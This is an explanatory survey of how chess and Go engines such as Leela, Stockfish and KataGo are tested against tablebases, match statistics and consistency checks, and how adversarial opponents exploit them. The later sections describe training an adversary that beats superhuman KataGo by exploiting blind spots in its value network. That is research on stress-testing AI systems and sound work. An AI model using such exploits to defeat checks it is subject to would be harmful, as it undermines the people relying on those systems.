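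A long win isn't always hard to find. In the longest one in this ending, which takes 66 moves, both of Leela's heads rate a winning move highest from the start. The policy head erred most often at distances from checkmate that few positions share, whether short or long. This fits the idea that networks make more errors on positions that are rare in their training data, but Haque measured rarity in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games.

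Search sometimes replaces a good move with a bad one, because averaging the value head's scores doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. In one pawn ending, the policy head's top choice, by a small margin, is a pawn move that wins. The value head gives 0.11 after that move and 0.15 after a king move that only draws, and Leela plays the king move at 400, 800 and 1,600 visits. The win becomes clear only on White's eighth move, after both sides have promoted a pawn, when White's new queen gives a check that wins Black's. The search reaches these positions at about 2,200 visits. The average for the pawn move then jumps, and Leela plays it from 2,700 visits. In a five-piece position, the policy head again chose a winning move, but every search of between 37 and 80,187 visits chose a move that only draws.

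### Stockfish and Leela compared

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Stockfish 15.1 with Lc0 0.29 in 17 endings with three to five pieces. The comparison covered 18.4 million won and drawn positions, including a 1% sample of six endings in which White has two pieces against a single black pawn.

The paper reports "raw policy" results for both programs but doesn't define the term for Stockfish, which has no policy head. It describes the moves as coming from the network alone, so Stockfish most likely scored the position after each legal move and played the one with the best score, perhaps with its usual small search of captures. If so, the paper compares Stockfish's evaluation function with Leela's policy head, although Leela usually plays better when its value head chooses the move.

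Two more details make the figures hard to interpret. Sadmine and colleagues set both programs to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting offered. Haque's thesis mentions that Stockfish is designed to play some weaker moves at its lower skill levels. If the rating setting had the same effect, some of Stockfish's errors were by design. Version 15.1 also contained the older handwritten evaluation, so some errors in lopsided endings may not come from the network.

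| Positions, without search | Stockfish 15.1 | Lc0 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| All won positions | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All drawn positions | 1.67% | 1.07% |
| Queen against rook, drawn | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Rook against pawn, won | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Queen and rook against pawn, drawn | 0.54% | 3.44% |
| All won positions with five pieces | 1.40% | 1.66% |

The last row adds up the published counts for the six five-piece endings. Leela is ahead over all the won positions, but Stockfish is ahead in those with five pieces, which are counted at only a hundredth of their true number. The overall averages therefore depend on the mix of endings and don't establish which program handles endings better. Leela's error rate in drawn positions with queen against rook also differs between studies, at 2.0% in 2021 and 4.6% in 2023. Sadmine and colleagues don't name the network they used, so the reason for the difference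 is unclear.

When the test was repeated with 400 nodes on four sets of positions where the programs had differed most, both made far fewer errors, and Leela stayed ahead. But comparing the programs at equal node counts favours Leela, because Stockfish examines far more positions in the same time.

In won positions with queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish was about five times as likely to err when White was attacking the pawn, even though most people would try capturing the pawn first. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions that Stockfish got wrong, but in only 57.5% of those it got right. In most of the other endings, both programs erred less often when the pawn was under attack.

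Sadmine and colleagues also tried to compare the scores themselves. In four-piece positions where only one program erred, they calculated how many centipawns the bad move lost. The average was -408 when Leela had erred and +282 when Stockfish had. They conclude that Leela evaluates its bad positions more accurately. This is weak evidence, because a centipawn doesn't mean the same thing in both programs and the calculation doesn't compare either score with the true value.

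### KataGo in solved Go endings

Go can't have tablebases like those of chess, because a Go board fills up with stones while captures leave fewer pieces on a chessboard. But late in a Go game, safe stones may divide the board into small areas that don't affect one another. An exact solver can then analyse each area separately and use combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games made up of independent parts, to calculate where to play first.

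Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to test KataGo 1.12.4. They started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endings. In each, White moves first and can win by half a point. They modified the problems so that the solver could separate the areas, then generated easier positions from them. The table shows how often KataGo, using a strong network, chose a winning move.

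| Positions | Number | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58% | 74% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 62% | 77% |
| Later positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94% | 98% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The hard problems have only one or two winning moves, while many of the easier positions have four to ten. More search raised KataGo's success rate at first, but the rate began to fall as Husna and Müller increased the search towards 102,400 visits.

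In one original problem, White's only winning move is K1, so White's chance of winning should be 100%. KataGo's estimate stayed below 40% for every move, and after 25,600 visits it had spent almost all of its search on a losing move. In one of the modified problems, KataGo gave losing moves a high chance of winning. It found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later abandoned it.

Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver from won positions. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from positions in the perfectly played games (109 of 120, according to the talk by Haque and colleagues). The solver won all 120 when it had the winning side.

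In 345 of the simplified positions, KataGo's policy head always chose a winning move, but it chose the move that gains most locally only 73% of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that the network has learned to find any win but hasn't learned small differences between moves. Those differences decide the hard problems, where half a point is at stake. Few ordinary games depend on such exact counting, so these failure rates overstate how often KataGo misplays a typical ending.

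### Perfect results with badly wrong scores

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero-style programs for tic-tac-toe, a game so small that they could check the score of every legal position. The programs soon played optimally against a perfect opponent, but many of their scores were badly wrong. According to the paper's figures, about 4% of all positions had a squared error above 3. The maximum is 4, which occurs when the network scores a won position as a certain loss or the reverse.

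The largest errors were in positions that rarely or never came up in training. A program that plays well avoids most of these positions, and in tic-tac-toe even a short search often reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. The test games also began from the empty board, so they don't show that the program would play perfectly from every position. Training from random starting positions almost eliminated the large errors, but the policy and value heads were still often inconsistent with each other.

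For larger games, Grupen and colleagues made the program play the moves it considered worst and checked the resulting endings. In Connect Four they collected 52,768 positions with a squared error above 1, and the average error was 2.36. These positions prove that large errors exist but don't show how common they are, because Grupen and colleagues kept only the positions the network had misjudged.

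Neumann and Gros also tested Connect Four networks on positions from the networks' own games. They measured the value error against the results of those games and against values from an exact solver. Larger networks came closer to the solver's values, so they had learned more than how to predict their own program's mistakes.

Kong, Ram and Yu tested moves instead of scores in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026). In 60 Connect Four games that their AlphaZero-style programs played against themselves, 78.5% of the moves matched a solver's choice, and every game had at least one mismatch. On positions reached by random moves, 33 of 56 moves (59%) matched. These rates aren't comparable with the chess error rates because the Connect Four solver also takes speed into account, so a slower win counts as a mismatch.

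The second game was Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces out of a rectangular grid. A player picks a square and removes it together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top left corner loses. On square boards, a player can win simply by leaving one row and one column of equal length, then copying the opponent's moves. The program made no mistakes in sample games on square boards, but on a 10 by 11 board, where no such shortcut exists, it found a winning move in only 47% of the won positions.

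Kong and colleagues also found that in 117 of 814 Connect Four positions that were lost under perfect play, the losing side went on to win because the opponent made a mistake. Such games train the value head to output +1 where the true value is -1. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's best moves to the training, the program played 60 perfect games of Chomp from the starting position on the 10 by 11 board, but it still erred in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves.

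### Checking every position of a game

A complete check needs a list of all positions, an independent solver for their true values, and a network that always gives the same output for the same position. One evaluation per position then settles the matter. Let v(s) be the true value for the player to move and s' the position after the network's move. The move is correct if

v(s) = -v(s').

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. If this holds in every position of a game that must end, such as Connect Four, the network plays perfectly.

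In November 2026, Garrido Merchán applied such checks to networks whose weights the language model Claude Sonnet 5 had written directly from the rules of each game, without training. These networks choose moves instead of scoring positions. Six passed in every position, including those for tic-tac-toe, a four-by-four version of Othello and a small version of Connect Four with 104,399 unfinished positions. The Connect Four check took about 100 seconds and would work equally well for a trained network.

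Most of these networks could pass only with a list of exceptions that gave the right move for each. The small Connect Four network had 751 exceptions, less than 1% of its positions. For the chess endings, a complete list would have amounted to a tablebase, so Garrido Merchán tested those networks without such a list.

The chess results show that a network can preserve a win without making progress towards it. With king and queen against king, the network found every checkmate in one and never allowed an avoidable stalemate or gave away its queen. But only 39% of its moves brought checkmate closer, and it won 9% of 3,000 games against the best defence. In the studies of Leela, any move that preserves the win counts as correct, so the tiny error rates don't show that Leela would complete every win. Haque, Wei and Müller left that question for later work.

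Checking every position soon becomes impossible as pieces are added, because each extra chess piece can stand on about 60 squares and so multiplies the number of positions by roughly 60. Standard Connect Four has about 10^13 positions. At 40,000 positions per second, Leela's speed in 2021, a network would need about eight years to evaluate them all. Shannon put the number of chess positions at about 10^43. Evaluating those would take more than 10^30 years, and nobody could compute or store the correct values to check against. In *Deep Dive on Checkers Endgame Data*, Wang, Müller and Schaeffer (2023) suggest learning an evaluation from existing endgame tables instead of building ever larger ones. That may help a program play, but a learned evaluation can be wrong, so it can't replace exact tables for checking scores.

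Where a table of solved positions exists, checking a random sample is a practical alternative to checking every position. If a tester checks a million random positions and finds no errors in the evaluation function's scores, the error rate is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. Across a table of trillions of positions, the function could still be wrong about millions of them.

### From endings to full chess and Go

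Errors in solved positions prove that a strong program can be wrong even after a search, but they don't give its error rate for the rest of the game. Leela's errors increased as the number of pieces rose from three to five, but nobody can extend that trend to 32 pieces, because the difficulty also depends on how familiar the positions are and how many moves preserve the result. Tablebase positions are also a poor sample of real games, because they include every legal arrangement of the pieces, however unlikely, and count each one equally.

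The errors matter less in practice than you would expect from the percentages, because chess programs can look up tablebases during a search and replace the network's score with the true value. An error in a seven-piece ending then does harm only if the program has no tables. Tablebases don't cover twelve-piece positions, so they can't correct the same kind of error there.

Self-play results can show that a strong program makes mistakes in full games, even without solved positions to check against. Haque and colleagues point out that both White and Black win games when a strong program plays itself. Under perfect play, every game from the same starting position would have the same result, so some of these games must contain mistakes. The argument doesn't show where the mistakes are or whether the network's scores caused them.

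The newest chess engine versions in these studies are Stockfish 15.1 and Lc0 0.29. Their error rates shouldn't be applied to current versions, because Stockfish's evaluation has changed a lot since then. Anyone can repeat the test on Stockfish 19, because the program and the tablebases are free. In a better test, the tester would name the network, switch off any strength limit and record the score as well as the move. The tester could then count the drawn positions that Stockfish scores above +100 and the won positions that it scores near zero. Unlike the error rates for moves, these counts would measure the evaluation function directly.

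## Testing with matches and consistency checks

Chess tablebases only cover positions with up to seven pieces, so nobody can look up the true value of a typical middlegame position. Testers can count how many games a program wins, or compare its scores for related positions whose true values must agree. A match tests the whole program, while comparing scores can reveal errors in the scores themselves.

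### How Stockfish's volunteers test a network

A developer who has trained a new network for Stockfish uploads it to Fishtest, where volunteers' computers run games between Stockfish with the new network and the current version. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires the network's file name to include the first 12 digits of the file's hash, a code calculated from its contents, so anyone can check that their copy matches the network in the test record.

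Fishtest's server decides when to stop with a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares two hypotheses about how much the change gains. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives 0.5 and 2.5 as Stockfish's usual values for slower games. The server keeps calculating how many times more likely the results would be if the gain were 2.5 than if it were 0.5, and takes the natural logarithm of that ratio. The change passes when the logarithm reaches 2.94, a ratio of 19 to 1, and fails at -2.94. Tests of clearly good or bad changes reach one of these limits quickly. A change that really gains only 0.5 passes about 5% of the time, and one that gains 2.5 fails about 5% of the time.

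In February 2026, Stockfish's developers tested SFNNv13, a network design that doubled the size of one of the small later layers from 16 to 32. In slower games, the new version won 9,833, lost 9,509 and drew 18,560, according to Stockfish's *Releases* (2026). With each draw counted as half a point, it scored 50.43% over 37,902 games, a gain of 3.0 Elo.

According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, the server counts games in pairs, and each pair has five possible results. In each pair, the two versions play the same opening twice, swapping colours for the second game.

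| Points for the new version | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 35 | 4,074 | 10,408 | 4,400 | 34 |

An opening that favours White helps each version once, so much of the luck cancels out within each pair of games. The standard deviation is 0.24 points per game when counted in pairs, compared with 0.36 for single games. Without pairing, the test would have needed about 2.2 times as many games for the same precision.

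The bounds of 0.5 and 2.5 are in normalized Elo, which divides the lead by this standard deviation so that the length of a test doesn't depend on how many games are draws. SFNNv13's lead over an even score was 0.00427 points per game, which gives a normalized gain of

g = 347.4 × 0.00427 / 0.240 = 6.18.

For N games and bounds a and b, the logarithm is then approximately

N × (b - a) × (g - (a + b)/2) / 347.4² = 37,902 × 2 × (6.18 - 1.5) / 120,687 = 2.94,

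which is just enough to pass. The 95% margin of error is about 1.7 ordinary Elo either way. The estimate of 3.0 is probably a little high, because a test that stops as soon as the results look good tends to stop on a lucky streak.

The same network had failed a test in fast games, winning 49,649 and losing 49,635 of 189,184. It passed a third test, with longer games and several processor threads, where it gained about 4.5 Elo, and the developers adopted it.

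With so many tests, some useless changes will pass by luck. For version 15, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept 200. If all 13,000 had been useless, about 650 would have passed a single test with a 5% error rate. Changes normally have to pass a fast test and then a slower one, which would have reduced that number to about 30. The server also checks for computers whose results differ suspiciously from everyone else's.

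### What a match establishes

A passed test is good evidence that the new version scores more points against the old one, at that time limit and from those openings. The test measures the network together with its speed and the search, which is why SFNNv13 gained nothing in fast games but 3 Elo in slower ones.

Winning a match doesn't show that any particular score is right. SFNNv13 won 324 more games than it lost, but the record doesn't show which scores improved or whether others got worse. Two versions of Stockfish are also trained on much the same data. If both overrate the same fortress, neither can exploit the other's mistake, and the match result won't reflect it. A match also can't show whether scores are calibrated, because the search depends mainly on their order.

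### The logic of a consistency check

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to find wrong scores without knowing the right ones. The tester looks for a relation P between positions that guarantees a relation Q between their true values. If P holds for two positions but the program's scores violate Q, at least one score is wrong. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

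Suppose White is in check and has only one legal move. Playing it can't change the value of the position, because White has no choice. If a program gives White 0.6 before the move and 0.0 after it, on a scale from -1 to +1, the two errors must add up to at least 0.6, whatever the true value is. At least one score is therefore off by 0.3 or more, but the comparison doesn't show which one.

Passing such a check proves little. A network that scored every position as 0 would always pass this one. A program can also pass because its developers built the agreement in. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), the programs for Connect Four and a small version of Hex average the network's outputs over symmetric versions of the board, so a symmetry check can't fail. If the network gives 0.9 for a position and 0.1 for its mirror image, and the true value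 of both is 1, the program returns 0.5 for both, which is consistent but wrong. For Othello and 9 by 9 Go, the researchers only rotated and reflected the training examples at random. This encourages agreement but doesn't guarantee it, so the check can still find errors.

Whether a violation is an error also depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Rotating a board without pawns can't change the result under perfect play. But if a program plays worse on the rotated board, different scores for the two boards may both be accurate forecasts of its own results. This can't explain different scores before and after a forced move, because the same players continue from the same position.

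### Leela's inconsistent scores

Fluri and colleagues tested Lc0 0.29 with a search of 400 nodes per position. They used four checks:

- **Forced moves:** playing the only legal move doesn't change the value.
- **Board transformations:** if there are no pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value.
- **Position mirroring:** if White and Black exchange positions and the other player is now to move, the value for the player to move stays the same.
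- **Recommended moves:** playing the move that the program considers best should hardly change the score.

The check of board transformations used 200,000 randomly generated positions in which each side had the same four pieces and no pawns. Each of the other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The table shows how often the score changed by more than a given amount. A change of 0.1 equals 5 percentage points of expected score.

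| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Leela's scores were usually consistent, but large samples contained many clear errors. The 0.09% in the first row is about 180 positions in which rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than a quarter of the full scale.

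The 6.1% is not the share of ordinary positions that Leela misjudges. The test used positions without pawns, which are rare in real games, and Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest difference among seven transformations of each position, whereas the other checks compared only two scores. The rate for mirroring is probably very low because Leela turns the board towards the player to move, so a position and its mirror image give the network almost the same input. Leela has no similar step to make its scores agree after a quarter turn.

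A bad move really does change a position's value, so a change in score after a move is not always an error. But Fluri and colleagues defined a position's score as the score of its best move, so the scores before and after the recommended move both describe the position after it, and a large difference proves that at least one is wrong. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended moving a black rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move had given White an opportunity to checkmate.

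More search reduced these failures, but slowly. The table shows how often playing the recommended move changed the score by more than 0.1.

| Nodes | 1 | 100 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 32.9% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Searching eight times as many nodes, 3,200 instead of 400, reduced the failures to about a fifth. For other thresholds, the failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. If the trend continued, reducing the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would take roughly another 18 times as much search.

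The figure for one node describes the network alone. It somewhat overstates the network's inconsistency, because a value head predicts the results of games in which the player doesn't always choose the best move. The score of a position should therefore equal the average of the scores after each move, weighted by how likely the program is to play that move. If a program plays a move worth 0.6 with 70% probability and a move worth 0 with 30%, the score should be 0.42 before the move and rise to 0.6 if the program plays the better one.

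Sandmann and colleagues applied this weighted check to the value head of Leela's T82 network. They note that training doesn't directly enforce the relation. In the puzzles that T82 gets wrong although its middle layers contain the solution, the value head agrees with the policy head before the move. It rates the position highly only after the solution move, when it gives an average winning chance of 75.6%.

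Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for failures. It started with 1,000 random positions without pawns and measured how much Leela's score changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It kept the positions with the largest changes, combined pairs by exchanging pieces, altered the results slightly, and repeated this for up to 20 generations. After several restarts, it had examined 50,000 positions, each with a search of 1,600 nodes.

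| Change in score | Random positions | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% to 3.8% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

The algorithm found fewer small inconsistencies than random sampling but many more large ones. Its rates are an even poorer guide to ordinary play than the random ones, since it selected positions for their errors. But they show that someone looking for a program's worst mistakes can find them more often than a random sample suggests. Researchers have gone further in Go by training opponents to steer games into positions where the program makes such mistakes.

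### The dispute over Stockfish

In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions, including endgames, checkmate problems and randomly generated positions. They found frequent violations, with at least some for every relation they tested. They presented these as evidence of problems in the program, and showed that their tool also works on the engines Komodo, Houdini and Gull.

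The relations tested included reflections, exchanged colours and recommended moves. Another was that replacing a piece with a stronger one can't make a position worse for its owner, which isn't strictly true. Suppose Black has only a king on h8 and is to move, and White has a king on a1 and a rook on g6. White is winning. If a queen replaces the rook, Black has no legal move and isn't in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. Such exceptions are rare, but a tester who counts them as errors would mark correct scores as wrong. This relation produced very few violations.

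Méndez and colleagues allowed for small differences between scores. After converting two scores x and y to the same point of view, they counted a violation only if the scores differed by more than a set number of centipawns and |x - y| / (|x| + |y|) also exceeded a set limit. The second condition keeps scores of +1000 and +1100 from counting as a violation, since White is winning either way.

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. They obtained nearly the same results with the original positions and search depth (10 moves, counting both players' moves). When they exchanged the colours, 30.9% of the pairs violated the strictest limits (10 centipawns and 0.05), and 10.5% violated the loosest (100 centipawns and 0.5).

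Martin and colleagues then varied the depth, the positions and the version. Greater depth alone didn't help. On the original positions, the rate of violations after exchanging colours rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points at depths of 15 and 20. The choice of positions mattered more. When they kept only the roughly 600 positions from real games, still at depth 10, violations of the loosest limits fell from about 10% to about 1%, although small differences became more common.

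Real positions and deeper search together had the largest effect. Martin and colleagues took 21,000 positions from Lichess games, mirrored them left to right, and searched to depth 20. Averaged across all the limits, 3.4% of the pairs were violations, and there were almost no violations at limits above 30 centipawns. Stockfish 16 gave similar results.

Large disagreements still occurred at depth 20. In a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish 15 scored +0.66, a slight advantage for White. With the colours exchanged, the score should have been -0.66, but it was -2.17, a decisive advantage for Black. The sizes of the two scores differ by 151 centipawns, a relative difference of 151 / (66 + 217) = 0.53, so the pair violates even the loosest limits. With medium limits (25 centipawns and 0.25), the pair agreed at every depth from 12 to 19, disagreed at 20, 22 and 24, and agreed again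 from 25 to 30. The result of a check may therefore change from one depth to the next.

Martin and colleagues also ran Stockfish for up to 15 minutes on each of 200 realistic positions. For every position, they found a depth beyond which the violations stopped. This supports their claim that deep searches usually agree, but 200 positions can't rule out rare exceptions. If 1% of positions were exceptions, a sample of 200 would include none about 13% of the time.

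### Why the order of moves changes the score

Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Stockfish generates the legal moves in an arbitrary order that depends on the squares, so reflecting the board changes the order in which it examines the corresponding moves.

Pure alpha-beta search would return the same score regardless of move order. In Stockfish the order matters, because the program searches moves less deeply, or skips them, if they come late and look unpromising. A strong move that comes early in one version of the position may come late in the other, and a shallow search may then miss it.

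To test this explanation, Martin and colleagues changed Stockfish's code so that it generated the corresponding moves of both positions in the same order. They counted a difference as explained only if it disappeared completely. The table gives the results for exchanged colours.

| Positions | Depth | Differences explained by move order |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 10.0% |
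| Lichess | 10 | 64.5% |
| Lichess | 20 | 4.9% |

By this strict standard, move order therefore explains most differences at depth 10 but few at depth 20. When Martin and colleagues also counted a difference as explained if less than 0.4 pawns of it remained, move order explained about half of the differences at depth 20. But this standard is generous, because the typical difference in the Lichess positions was already only 0.06 pawns.

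The differences were largest when Stockfish found a forced checkmate in one version of a position but not in the other. This happened in more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess ones. Using the same move order for both versions brought the difference below 0.4 pawns in about 45% of these random cases and 60% of the Lichess cases. Martin and colleagues couldn't explain the rest.

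They call the inconsistency "a feature, not a bug". The developers have little reason to make the order independent of the board's orientation, because doing so would take time without making the program stronger. The inconsistency is therefore not a programming error, but at depth 20 at least one of the two scores for Carlsen's position was still wrong by 75 centipawns or more, and a user who saw only one of them had no warning. Méndez and colleagues were right that the scores contradict each other, but Martin and colleagues showed that most of the contradictions reveal little about how Stockfish performs in the long searches that strong players use. The four titled players whom Martin and colleagues interviewed considered a depth of 10 too low for any purpose.

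### Separating the network's errors from the search's

The most direct method is to compare the scores before any search. Stockfish's "eval" command prints its evaluation of the current position, and a tester can limit Leela's search to one node. If the network scores two equivalent positions differently, the network is inconsistent. If it scores them equally but the scores differ after a search, the search caused the difference.

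Some checks suggest from the start whether an inconsistency comes from the network or the search. When a network's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, exchanging the colours hardly changes that input, so a large difference after a search comes mainly from the search. Rotating the board gives the network an input that may never have appeared in training. Leela's failures on rotated boards therefore probably begin in the network, although only a test at one node could confirm this. With forced moves, either the network or the search can cause the inconsistency. A search of the same depth reaches one move further when it starts after the forced move, so it may find a threat that the earlier search missed.

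A tester can also change the evaluation function and keep the search the same. Fluri and colleagues did this with Stockfish 15.1, which could still use its handwritten function instead of its neural network. They first gave each version enough nodes to play about as well as Leela with 400 nodes. The network version needed 81,000 nodes and the handwritten version needed about 4.1 million. They then also ran the handwritten version with 81,000 nodes. The table shows how often the score changed by more than 0.1.

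| Evaluation and nodes | Recommended moves | Mirroring | Forced moves | Transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 81,000 | 15.8% | 15.3% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Handwritten, 4.1 million | 8.5% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Handwritten, 81,000 | 13.5% | 14.8% | 15.4% | 19.2% |

At equal strength, the handwritten function was more consistent on three of the four checks, so a match between the two versions would not have revealed the difference. When both versions searched the same number of nodes, it lost this advantage. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation function. The results for individual checks suggest that the answer depends on the check. At 81,000 nodes, the two functions failed about equally often on mirrored positions, as expected if the search causes those failures. On transformed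 boards, the handwritten function failed more than three times as often as the network, so the evaluation function clearly mattered there.

These rates can't show whether Stockfish is less consistent than Leela, because Fluri and colleagues converted Stockfish's centipawns into expected results with Stockfish's own curve. They point out that this curve exaggerates differences compared with Leela's scale.

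The newest versions in these experiments are Stockfish 16 and Lc0 0.29, so the rates don't apply to Stockfish 19. But a user who doubts a score can easily repeat the colour exchange on a single position.

### Language models as judges of chess positions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, December 2025) applied similar checks to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received each position as a line of text and returned a score in centipawns. Five of the six answered without a separate reasoning step, so search could not have caused their inconsistencies.

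The researchers rotated the board by 180 degrees in 500 positions without pawns and kept only the pairs in which Stockfish 16.1 gave the original and rotated positions nearly equal scores. No model's two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often refused to score the rotated positions. In 818 answers they said this was because one side had more than one king, although each side had exactly one in every position. These models had misread the text, which is a more basic failure than misjudging a position. In a separate test with positions from early in real games, each model scored the same position twice, once from chess notation and once from a description in ordinary sentences. The two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other in 54.2% to 97.4% of the pairs, depending on the model.

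Average errors on rotated boards concealed most of the failures because they covered only pairs in which a model gave an ordinary score to both positions. DeepSeek Chat's average difference was 997 centipawns over 32 of the 500 pairs, and GPT-5.1's was 2,531 over 366. Across all 500 pairs, DeepSeek was consistent in 1.6% and GPT-5.1 in 2.8%, despite DeepSeek's lower average. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of consistent pairs alongside any average. They tested no models released after 2025.

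## Finding opponents and positions that the network misjudges

A random sample of positions can easily miss a program's worst errors. A targeted search, such as the genetic algorithm used on Leela, finds more of them. Researchers can also train a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed target program. Training rewards moves that led to wins, so the adversary learns to reach positions that the target misjudges, even if they are rare in other games.

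An adversary's wins prove that an opponent can start from an empty board and, using only legal moves, reach positions that the target network misjudges, while the target chooses its own moves. A random sample of positions would show how common these errors are, but the adversary's win rate doesn't, because the adversary creates the positions on purpose.

An early public example came in March 2016, when Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest human Go players, beat AlphaGo in game 4 of their match after losing the first three. Lee played an unexpected move 78 in the centre of the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake, that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. One game can't show whether Lee had found a class of misjudged positions,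 and outsiders couldn't search for more such positions without the network's weights.

### Stones that should not matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for errors in positions close to ordinary play. They added one or two pointless stones, usually inside one player's territory, to positions from 99 games by programs and professionals. They used KataGo with 800 visits as a reference and counted a stone as pointless if it changed the reference's estimated chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. They then looked for altered positions where a network's estimate had been within 15 points of the reference before the change but was at least 50 points away after it.

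With two stones, the search found at least one such position in every game for the networks of KataGo and ELF OpenGo, and in 98% of the games for Leela Zero. Errors of this size were still rare among the altered positions, since each game offered about 600,000 of them and the search tried about 6,000 per game on KataGo's network.

Playing strength didn't prevent large errors in a network's scores. KataGo wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both use 800 visits. But when Lan and colleagues looked for errors of at least 70 points, they found them in 94% of the games with KataGo's network and 84% with Leela Zero's.

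Search helped. In 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, adding two stones caused a badly wrong score in 89% of the games when KataGo used 25 visits and in 58% when it used 50. At 50 visits, the added stones caused a losing move in 68% of the games (the paper's abstract gives 58%, but its detailed results give 68%). In one position, KataGo saved four of its own stones instead of capturing a much larger group, a mistake that amateurs could recognize. The tests used at most 50 visits, which is very little search for KataGo.

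The network makes these mistakes partly because its input includes the most recent moves. The pointless stones come last in the record, and the policy head relies heavily on the last move. When Lan and colleagues averaged its output over two orders of the same moves, the share of games in which a single stone could cause a losing move fell from 84% to 58%.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that such a position might never arise in a real game, because KataGo would have had to play one of the pointless moves itself. They add that anyone who could force an opponent's moves would have easier ways to win. Their own adversary could only place its own stones or pass, like any other player.

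### Training an opponent against KataGo

KataGo did not change while the adversary trained. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and use the output, but it had no access to the weights. Anyone who downloads a program has at least this much access.

The adversary began with random weights and a network of 6 blocks, compared with KataGo's 40. It played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Its search took KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy head instead of its own, so it could exploit mistakes that a good player wouldn't make.

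An untrained program would lose every game against a strong version of KataGo, so the adversary first played early, weak versions. It moved on to the next version once it was winning more than half its games. When it could beat the strongest network, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass. In human games, the players then remove stones that could not have escaped capture, but KataGo's computer rules counted every stone left on the board. KataGo passed while such stones were still in its territory, which kept that territory from counting. In 250 games played without search, KataGo's value head gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning after its final move, but it won only 1.2% of them. Lan and colleagues objected that KataGo would have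 won these games under the usual way of counting. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing early, which stopped this adversary completely, and they trained another.

Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo's network, and less than 2% as many games as KataGo's training used. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo when KataGo played without the restriction on passing.

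| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that this network is stronger than any human from about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on a fast home computer. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so chance can shift it by about 12 points either way. But even a 60% win rate would be remarkable for this adversary, which was ranked as a beginner on a public Go server and lost to a novice on the research team.

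The adversary also won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, although it had trained only against KataGo and its search still predicted KataGo's replies. Both programs played at a superhuman level, so a beginner should have won none of these games.

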